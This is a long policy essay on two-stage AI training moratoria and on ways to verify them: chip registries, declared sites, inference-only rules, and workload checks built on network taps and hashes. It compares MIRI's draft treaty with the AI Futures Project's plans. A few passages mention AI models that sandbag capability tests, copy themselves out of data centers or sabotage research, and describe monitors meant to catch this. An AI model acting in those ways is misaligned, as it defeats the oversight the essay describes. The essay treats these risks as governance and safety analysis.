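# Using an AI moratorium to build the verification that would end it

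## The proposal and the argument for it

An AI moratorium is a halt, agreed among states or imposed by one, on training AI models above a set size or capability. Several researchers and policy groups have proposed a moratorium with two stages. Governments would first halt the training of the most capable models by simple means, such as controlling the chip supply and monitoring large data centers. During the halt, they would develop better ways to check what AI chips are computing. Training would resume within agreed limits once those methods worked, rather than on a date fixed beforehand. Whether the halt could end this way depends on six assumptions, and understanding them requires some idea of what training is.

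### Training, inference and compute

A large AI model is in practice a file of many billions of numbers. To set those numbers during training, chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce them. Each round of adjustments starts from the result of the last, so the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links. Developers therefore gather tens of thousands of chips or more in one data center, or in a few closely linked ones, and keep them running for weeks or months. Frontier training means training runs that would produce models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

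People in the field call processing power "compute". They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × running time

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP) in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at full load, before cooling and other equipment. A secret project with 10,000 such chips would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to reach the same total. Proposals for a halt therefore concentrate on large clusters. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, so the calculation changes over time.

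Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It uses the same chips as training, but each request occupies only a few of them for a short time. Requests can also be processed independently, so a provider can spread them across sites with no fast link between them. A halt on training can leave inference running, which lets the public keep the AI services it already has.

Training and inference are not fully separate, because models now produce some of the data used to train later models. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies under an inference-only rule could stockpile such data for use once training resumes. Their engineers would also keep making inference more efficient. The group still thinks the rule would leave companies no way to do frontier training.

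### Why rivals ask for verification

Suppose two rival states promise to stop frontier training. Both are better off keeping the promise than racing, but each is worst off if it stops while the other secretly trains a stronger model. Because neither can see into the other's data centers, each has a reason to refuse the deal, or to sign it and keep a hidden program as insurance.

Verification is meant to remove that reason. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, defines it in general terms as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The Board expects a working system to detect and deter violations, and to let a compliant party prove its compliance. Without that proof, a rival would struggle to distinguish a state that keeps its word from one that cheats.

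Most of what outsiders can check is hardware. Researchers cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything reliable about them to another party, and algorithms and data are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, track and withhold. The Board estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also notes that the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so developers will not be able to do without chips soon. However, the Board expects some governments to resist inspection because the location and capacity of data centers can reveal strategic secrets.

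The Board judges that verifiers can establish, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. This assumes some access and trust. For rivals who might tamper with the instruments, the Board says sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Expert views on such a system between states range from an optimistic estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is totally impossible.

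The two-stage proposal starts from this gap, and from the fact that a ban is easier to check than a limit. An inspector or an electricity meter can confirm that a cluster is switched off. Checking a cluster that may run some jobs but not others is harder, because someone has to establish what the chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets. The Board mentions power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing hardware, but concedes that these cannot show what a chip is computing. The parties therefore begin with a ban, which they can check with stopgap controls: limits on chip supply, declared sites, power and satellite monitoring, clusters switched off or disconnected, and human inspectors. Meanwhile, they build a verification regime, which consists of the tools, rules and staff that let each party check the others. They reach readiness when the regime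 works well enough for limited training to resume under it, and they then replace the ban with a limit.

The AI Futures Project has sketched a domestic version of the same sequence for American companies. Its first option would require them to use all their compute for inference for outside customers, as "a stopgap until measures that allow resuming training are implemented". Later options would allow some training under auditors with extensive access inside the companies. The group believes that the US government could impose the first option today with almost no preparation. A government has legal power over its own companies, can threaten harsh penalties and can protect whistleblowers. It lacks these powers in a rival's territory, so the domestic case provides little evidence about how long a halt between states would hold.

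### Three other designs

The parties could instead build the verification tools first and halt afterwards. Engineers could then test the tools on real frontier runs, and nobody would have to trust the stopgap controls for years. But frontier training would continue in the meantime. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow sixteenfold in two years, which is the optimistic estimate for the build. Nothing would force the parties to finish, either, because each could claim that the tools were not ready and keep training.

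A fixed-term halt ends on its set date, regardless of what has been built by then. The parties don't have to agree on what counts as ready, and it is easier to persuade a legislature or a company's investors to accept. But a government that dislikes the coming limits need only wait for the halt to end. Some smaller restraints now under discussion are also time-limited. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic's own first experiment lasts 14 days per model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says this offer left him nearly speechless. These waits restrict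 what a company does with a new model, but it can continue training with older models in the meantime.

An indefinite halt has no finishing condition, but one bill in the US Congress combines it with a conditional halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, defined chiefly as systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. But having that agency in place would not show Beijing what American chips are doing, or show Washington what Chinese chips are doing. The bill is not law. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

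### The argument in six premises

The argument for the two-stage halt uses two quantities. The holding time is how long the stopgap controls can keep frontier training from happening anywhere. The build time is how long the verification regime takes to be ready, counted from the decision to build it.

1. **Finishing point.** The parties can define readiness in advance and can recognize it when they get there.
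2. **Holding time.** The stopgap controls hold for long enough to make a serious building program possible, which probably means years.
3. **Proof.** Engineers can show that the tools work while frontier training, the thing the tools are supposed to catch, is banned.
4. **Money.** Someone pays for the tools, the inspectors and any new hardware throughout the halt.
5. **Motive.** Those whose work or consent the project needs want to finish it, and go on wanting to.
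6. **Time.** The build time turns out shorter than the holding time.

Therefore the halt ends by completion, with training restarted under a working regime, and not by collapse.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. Without an agreed finishing point, a government that wants to resume training will declare the verification tools ready, and one that prefers the halt will find another defect in them. The halt then gradually becomes indefinite, or it collapses in a dispute that no agreed text can settle. If the controls fail before the tools are ready, someone trains secretly or openly while the states that complied do not. Those states fall behind without gaining anything and will be slower to sign the next agreement.

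A moratorium would stop the frontier training runs needed to test verification tools, so the parties could finish the tools and still have little reason to trust them. Building verification before the halt would avoid this problem, because there would be plenty of frontier runs to test against. With untested tools, the parties could restart on trust alone, which is roughly what verification was meant to make unnecessary, or they could stay halted.

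Without funding, the moratorium would pass without producing the verification needed to end it. A lack of will is harder to detect than a lack of money, because slow-walking (deliberately delaying work while claiming to support it) looks like ordinary engineering trouble from outside. A state that wants the moratorium for its own sake can keep the work unfinished for years, and a state that wants to escape it can also stall while the controls weaken.

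The sixth premise can fail even when the other five are true. The parties may be honest and well funded and still need seven years to build the verification tools when the controls last only five. That would be the mildest failure, because half-built tools might support a weaker agreement after the moratorium collapses.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, their joint probability would be 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. These figures are only illustrative, and the premises are not independent. For instance, more money shortens the time needed to build the verification, and a government that wants to finish will also guard the controls better. Such links make the joint probability higher than multiplication gives, but they also mean that one failure can cause others.

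The argument assumes that a halt has already started, and it does not cover whether the training that resumes afterwards is safe. Someone could accept all six premises and still think that a halt is a bad idea, or that no government will ever order one.

### The political position at the end of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they asked the US government to support joint work between countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow frontier development deliberately. This request fits the build-first design at least as well as the two-stage one. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, joint regulation of the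 pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety with export controls left in place. In a sequel on 30 November, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That objection is much stronger against a halt that binds only one side than against one that both sides can verify, though it remains unproven that they could verify one. He would let regulators block individual models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

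At their May summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two governments added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and set the next exchange for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two leaders then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A day later Trump announced that they would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks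 includes it. Reports from Shenzhen mention no separate working session of the AI dialogue. The leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has meanwhile said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. No government appears to have agreed to halt frontier training, and the two-stage halt exists so far only in published plans.

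## Published plans that combine a halt with building verification

Two research groups have detailed plans of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario in which the United States and China halt training together, and a shorter proposal for American companies alone. Another approach is to build verification tools now without committing anyone to a halt. All of these would improve verification, but they differ on what would be allowed once it is finished.

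### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They believe developers are on course to build it before then. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

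The halt would begin when the leaders of the United States and China feared human extinction enough to sign an agreement, not when a particular technical event occurred. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was that worried in mid-2025. They want the text ready in advance and describe a staged route to the agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue against waiting for a clearer warning because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. Once developers had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive inspection than a ban on training.

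The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. These limits are low. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would cross the upper one in about seven hours. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the ban allows. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they chose a cautious level because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They kept the same thresholds in the version they presented in 2026 to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

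To maintain the halt at first, a coalition led by the United States and China would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Governments would look for the chips using a combination of company reports, supply-chain records, intelligence work, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. Scher and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in the monitored facilities, and governments would track new chips from the factory.

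Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together (the unit converts other chips into H100s by speed). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed they perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would take about five years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but could break the ban only by running the cluster for years or combining it with many others.

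The treaty would let the chips in monitored facilities keep running existing models, so a country that decided to break the treaty openly could return its chips to training at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. Their plan keeps the chips to balance political viability against safety. It calls for responding to an open violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately with other means of disrupting the violator's project.

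Controls on chips become less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start of the halt would take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, so monitors would have to watch clusters 27 times smaller. A sudden discovery could be worse because it would give little warning. The treaty would therefore restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

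During the halt, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips, beginning with ways to distinguish inference from training. A technical body would coordinate verification under an executive council, whose members would at first be the United States and China. Both countries could also check by their own means. The finished mechanisms would allow a wider range of safe uses of the chips with fewer inspections, but they would not end the ban on large training runs.

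Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other conditions include broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. The halt could last decades. Like the two-stage proposal, this treaty starts with a halt and uses it to build verification, but its conditions for ending the halt are much more demanding.

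### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants training to resume sooner. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government follows the group's recommendations.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario's main steps. Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks here only for himself. In the late 2020s, a run of alarming new models convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation. China agrees partly because it shares the worries about disruption and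 extinction, and partly because it is behind, so enforced parity would improve its position. The second motive would weaken if China caught up before the talks.

The scenario in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country publicly declaring its compute and the whole world pausing new training runs, probably under some form of inference-only verification. A long negotiation follows. Semafor also describes a temporary pause that gives the industry time to build "scaffolding" for safe development.

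Inference-only verification would make it impractical to train new models in data centers that run finished ones, perhaps by limiting the fast links that training needs. In its later proposal for American companies, the AI Futures Project says that *AI 2040* uses this kind of retrofit to get a reliable check in place relatively quickly, and that the speed depends on preparation. Plan A therefore includes building some of the verification tools before the halt, which makes it less exposed than a plan that starts with no tools.

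The agreement relies on three controls. First, the two countries take joint control of new chips, which Alexander considers easy because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through customer records. Finally, both countries move nearly all chips into licensed, mutually audited data centers, which the group calls "whitesites".

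The group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's modeling of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty, and says team members had different intuitions. The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, a round number used only for illustration, 150,000 would stay hidden. That is more than the 100,000 in the earlier training example, although a cheater would have to gather most of them in one place and power them to train on that scale. Alexander reports that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

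During the halt, engineers would install technology in the whitesites that lets each government see what the other's chips are doing. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready, and that he has recommended grants to organizations working on it. Auditors from both countries would then check the equipment for tampering, and other auditors would work in the chip factories to make sure new chips went to the whitesites.

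Larger-scale training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities. Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, do the training in monitored data centers. The two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and set systems of that level to work on alignment.

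*AI 2040* also differs from MIRI's treaty in that it would make all AI research public, whereas the treaty would restrict dangerous research. The AI Futures Project argues that publication makes verification easier, broadens the debate on safety, and discourages companies from working on capabilities, since a company that pays for a discovery has to share it with its rivals. A commenter on the project's announcement objected that most advances in AI have spread through free publication, and that someone could publish an algorithm efficient enough to make chip controls useless. Someone replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and claims of safety. Neither side gave evidence on how fast research would move under either rule.

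The group doesn't claim its plan is likely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance. He also reports their estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that the scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. This criticism is fair when applied to how the halt would start. It is weaker against the technical steps, which engineers and inspectors could test before any treaty existed.

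### A pause for American companies alone

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2040* with a domestic proposal. Its first step would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group wrote the proposal in less than a week and calls it tentative.

The group is confident that strict limits should start by the time AI reaches a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits would clearly be good today, while others think they would be neutral or only slightly good. All members favor an immediate trial of moderate limits so that officials and auditors gain experience.

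Legal penalties, auditors and whistleblowers would enforce the pause. The inference-only rule has a loophole, because a company could let an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that outside use was genuine.

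Meanwhile, the government would learn to measure the capabilities of models, including those that companies use only internally. It could combine private tests with a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks. A company might train its models to underperform on these tests, so auditors could train a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. The auditors could come from government agencies or independent firms.

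The pause would end once the government could enforce a looser rule. The group describes three such rules, one of which would divide each company's compute, for example 70% for outside customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for whatever the company likes. Regulators would struggle to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and give much of the benefit to its competitors.

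Another rule would let companies use an AI model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, and delay when a capable model could sabotage that work.

The group's preferred rule, if the government could carry it out well, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. The group gets roughly this figure from an example with three companies. If each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 42% (1 − 0.99^54), compared with 75% if they went at full speed. These numbers are guesses about something nobody has measured, and even 42% is enormous. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a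 one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm it disliked.

Competition limits how long a pause in one country can last, whether or not the verification tools are ready. The group estimates that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped, and it would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months. If auditing took longer than that to set up, competition could end the pause before auditing was ready to replace it.

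The rule would also be harder to use between countries, because one country's domestic law gives its rivals no assurance. The group warns that if governments tried an international halt without preparation, each country might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its GPUs (the chips used for AI). This would remove most of the AI services that an inference-only rule is meant to protect, and the public and industry would feel the loss immediately. The pressure to end the halt would then be strongest early on, before the verification tools had been developed much.

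A failed international halt could also be dangerous because countries would have large amounts of compute that they had not been using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of it to that purpose, and progress might then be faster than if there had never been a halt. This is a serious objection to any halt that leaves chips in place. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. The name borrows from nuclear deterrence and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down.

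### Preparing without a halt

Governments could do much of the preparation without deciding to halt anything. Someone who doubts that a slowdown would ever be worthwhile could still support the preparation as insurance. Even some writers who favor a slowdown give reasons for that doubt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets and impose costs on industry. Alexander supports Plan A but calls attempts to prevent technological progress one of history's worst bets.

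Under this approach, companies and governments improve what outsiders can see and check while training continues, with no trigger for a halt and no controls to enforce one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list on the economics blog Noahpinion, recommends disclosure of information from frontier AI companies so that outside experts can study trends and their effects. It describes more openness about AI science and capabilities as a return to earlier practice, since OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020. It also suggests that employees press their managers to publish again. Such disclosure would help a government judge whether it needed a slowdown, but it would not enable one rival state to check another.

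The AI Futures Project proposes more technical steps. Governments would negotiate with possible auditors in advance and test ways to check how companies divide their compute. The group would also fund software checks, such as cryptographic proofs that a computation followed the rules. These may be enough for companies under domestic law, but a state could tamper with its own data centers, so the group wants hardware for that case, such as network taps that record the traffic between machines. It would also act early to keep chips from going where inspectors couldn't find them.

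Preparation is worthwhile if p × S is greater than C, where p is the probability that a government will want a halt, S is the amount preparation would save if the halt happened, and C is the cost of preparation. At a probability of 5%, the saving would have to be more than 20 times the cost. That seems attainable if the alternative is to switch off most of a country's AI chips, even for a short time. The calculation assumes that preparation does no harm of its own, for example by giving governments a reason to postpone a halt they ought to start.

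Scher and colleagues fear that if a halt is delayed, chips will spread to more places and states may build secret facilities, leaving more to find when the halt begins. The AI Futures Project warns that if the government plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone, it may change its mind before then, or people may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones. The strongest plan would probably combine early preparation with an agreed condition for starting a halt, since preparation makes stopping easier but gives nobody a reason to stop.

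### What would allow training to resume

| Plan | What starts the halt | What holds it at first | What gets built | Who builds it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: draft treaty | US and Chinese leaders come to fear extinction | FLOP limits, monitored sites, inspectors, research restrictions | On-chip checks on use | A US–China-led coalition | Evidence of alignment, plus controls on misuse and a monitored project |
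| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Alarming models lead to a US–China deal | Declared compute, inference-only checks, control of new chips | Monitoring inside audited sites | Outside developers, with auditors from both countries | Working monitoring and a shared capability ceiling |
| AI Futures Project: US-only pause | Government decision, at the latest around Automated Coder | Law, auditors, all compute on outside inference | Auditing and capability tests | US government and independent auditors | A looser rule that auditors can enforce |
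| Preparation without a halt | Nothing | Nothing | Disclosure, auditing trials, verification tools | Companies, governments and researchers | Training never stops |

Even if verification worked, it would not show whether a model trained within the agreed limit was safe. Two countries that could monitor each other perfectly could still build a dangerous model together.

Scher and colleagues treat verification as necessary but far from sufficient. They accept that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to depend on it because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They also reject the hope that early human-level systems could quickly solve alignment. Such systems might not be capable enough, and developers might be unable to align them or control them while they worked on it.

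The AI Futures Project worries more about the halt collapsing. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. During a halt, anyone with hidden chips could keep training AI, and better algorithms would make those chips more useful. Friedman reports a 48% risk of failure in ten years. If that risk continued at a steady rate, an agreement would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting 25 years. That estimate applies to Plan A, and a stricter halt might be more or less fragile, but it suggests that a plan that needs decades carries a large risk of its own.

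Under Plan A, the parties would accept the risk of training more capable models to use them for alignment research. They would keep these models in guarded data centers with too little outgoing bandwidth for a model to copy itself out in any reasonable time, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander says these controls would not work for superintelligence, so the plan stops before building it. Scher and colleagues think such controls are unlikely to succeed even with early human-level systems. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a long halt or a controlled restart is more dangerous, and no experiment has yet settled that.

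Plan A also makes some use of safety evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. Verification would be enough to restart training below the ceiling, but the parties would need safety evidence to decide how high to set it. The risk cap in the American proposal uses safety evidence in much the same way, with assessors in place of treaty negotiators. The group has not ruled out a longer halt, which it calls "Plan S". An author wrote in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

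Before the parties could agree on when the halt should end, they would have to decide whether to require proof of alignment or only verification. Proof of alignment depends on a scientific advance that nobody can schedule, however quickly engineers complete the monitoring equipment. Engineers can finish the job if only verification is required, but the parties would still have to choose a first ceiling that they believe is safe. During the halt, they could base that belief only on evidence from models no more capable than those that existed when it began.

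## What has to be working before training resumes

If two governments agree that working verification will end the halt, and choose a first limit for the training that follows, they still need to define "working." So far, readiness means only that the regime works "well enough" for limited training to resume. The parties should define that phrase in numbers before the halt begins, when it is less obvious whom a strict standard would favor.

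A usable definition of "working" would have the parties agree, for each rule on the resumed training, on the smallest violation that matters, how likely the checks must be to catch it, and how quickly they must do so. The regime is ready once the checks meet those requirements at every site where training will resume and the parties have a procedure for handling alarms.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, offers a way to think about the required probability. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, borrows a rule from cryptography. A party that wants to keep its cheating secret has no reason to cheat if

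probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the penalty for getting caught were five times the potential gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 20% would be enough to deter it. The risk also accumulates, so a party that faced a 20% chance of detection every month would have only a 7% chance of staying hidden for a year (0.8^12). Rivals would probably still insist on a much higher chance of detection, because a government might believe that a secret model would give it a lasting military advantage, and hardly any penalty would outweigh that gain.

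### One data center under two rules

Power monitoring during a halt can be fairly crude and still work. In the earlier example, the data center's 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts if all of them were running. During the halt, the operator switches the cluster off and inspectors watch the power meter. If the operator secretly ran 1,000 of the chips, they would draw only 0.7 megawatts, which a careless inspector might miss, but they would need about 27 years to match what the full cluster does in 100 days.

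Suppose training has resumed with an illustrative limit of 10^25 FLOP per run. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster reaches that limit in just under three days. The operator reports that it completed ten separate permitted runs last month. A single forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied the same chips for the same 29 days and drawn the same power. To tell the two apart, inspectors have to find out whether each run started from scratch or continued from the previous run's result. That requires evidence about the model's weights at the start and end of each run, and those weights are among the operator's most valuable secrets.

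Meters and chip counts can't provide this evidence. Cankaya argues more generally that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to catch covert development. If the agreement limits capability as well as compute, as Plan A does, someone also has to test the finished models.

### Accounting for the chips

A regime for checking permitted training would have five parts: a chip registry with location checks, declared sites, workload verification, checks on restricted research, and a trained inspectorate. As of late 2026, companies use some location software commercially, but to enforce American export controls. The other parts exist as designs, prototypes or procedures inside individual companies.

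A registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, and record each sale or move. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, propose starting one by making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Auditors would compare these records with the chips that each country declares, and also check satellite images and electricity data. This should work well for recent chips, because so few companies make them.

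Keeping the registry accurate requires confirming where the chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example data center alone holds. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to confirm that the chips are still there.

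A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For Nvidia's two newest chip generations, the software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine. Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which would usually identify the country but not the building. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

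Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

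The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which can be met in several ways, including on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the point is sound and applies equally to inspections under a treaty.

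The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under the strictest option, chips would send signals that could be used to locate them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports CSET's September conclusion that this would also be the cheapest option.

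Nvidia's requirement and the bill both leave large gaps for a halt agreed between countries. They concern chips outside the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing from them about data centers in Texas, and they don't cover chips that Chinese companies make. China would also be unlikely to accept a registry based on software that reports to an American company. The two countries would need a registry that covered both on equal terms, with records both could inspect. Even then, knowing where a chip is would reveal little about how it is used. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent chips in another country without importing any.

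The second part of the regime is a set of declared sites that inspectors can visit. Each government would list its AI data centers and the number of chips at each, then let the other side count the chips. The technology is simple, but no agreement yet requires the United States or China to make such a declaration to the other. A declared site also needs a guarded boundary, because monitoring its cables is useful only if data can't leave some other way. Cankaya proposes that the parties continuously monitor who enters, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals.

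### Checking what the chips compute

Workload verification is meant to solve the problem of the ten runs. Cankaya presents a complete design as a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system.

The design depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula produces from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash again, but nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different hash. By handing over a hash, a party commits itself to the data without revealing them. For a single request to a model, the process works like this:

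1. The request enters a group of servers over a network cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, computes hashes of everything that crosses. It does not interpret any of the content.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator receives an identical signal. Both sides store the hashes and note the time. The operator computes the hashes again to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
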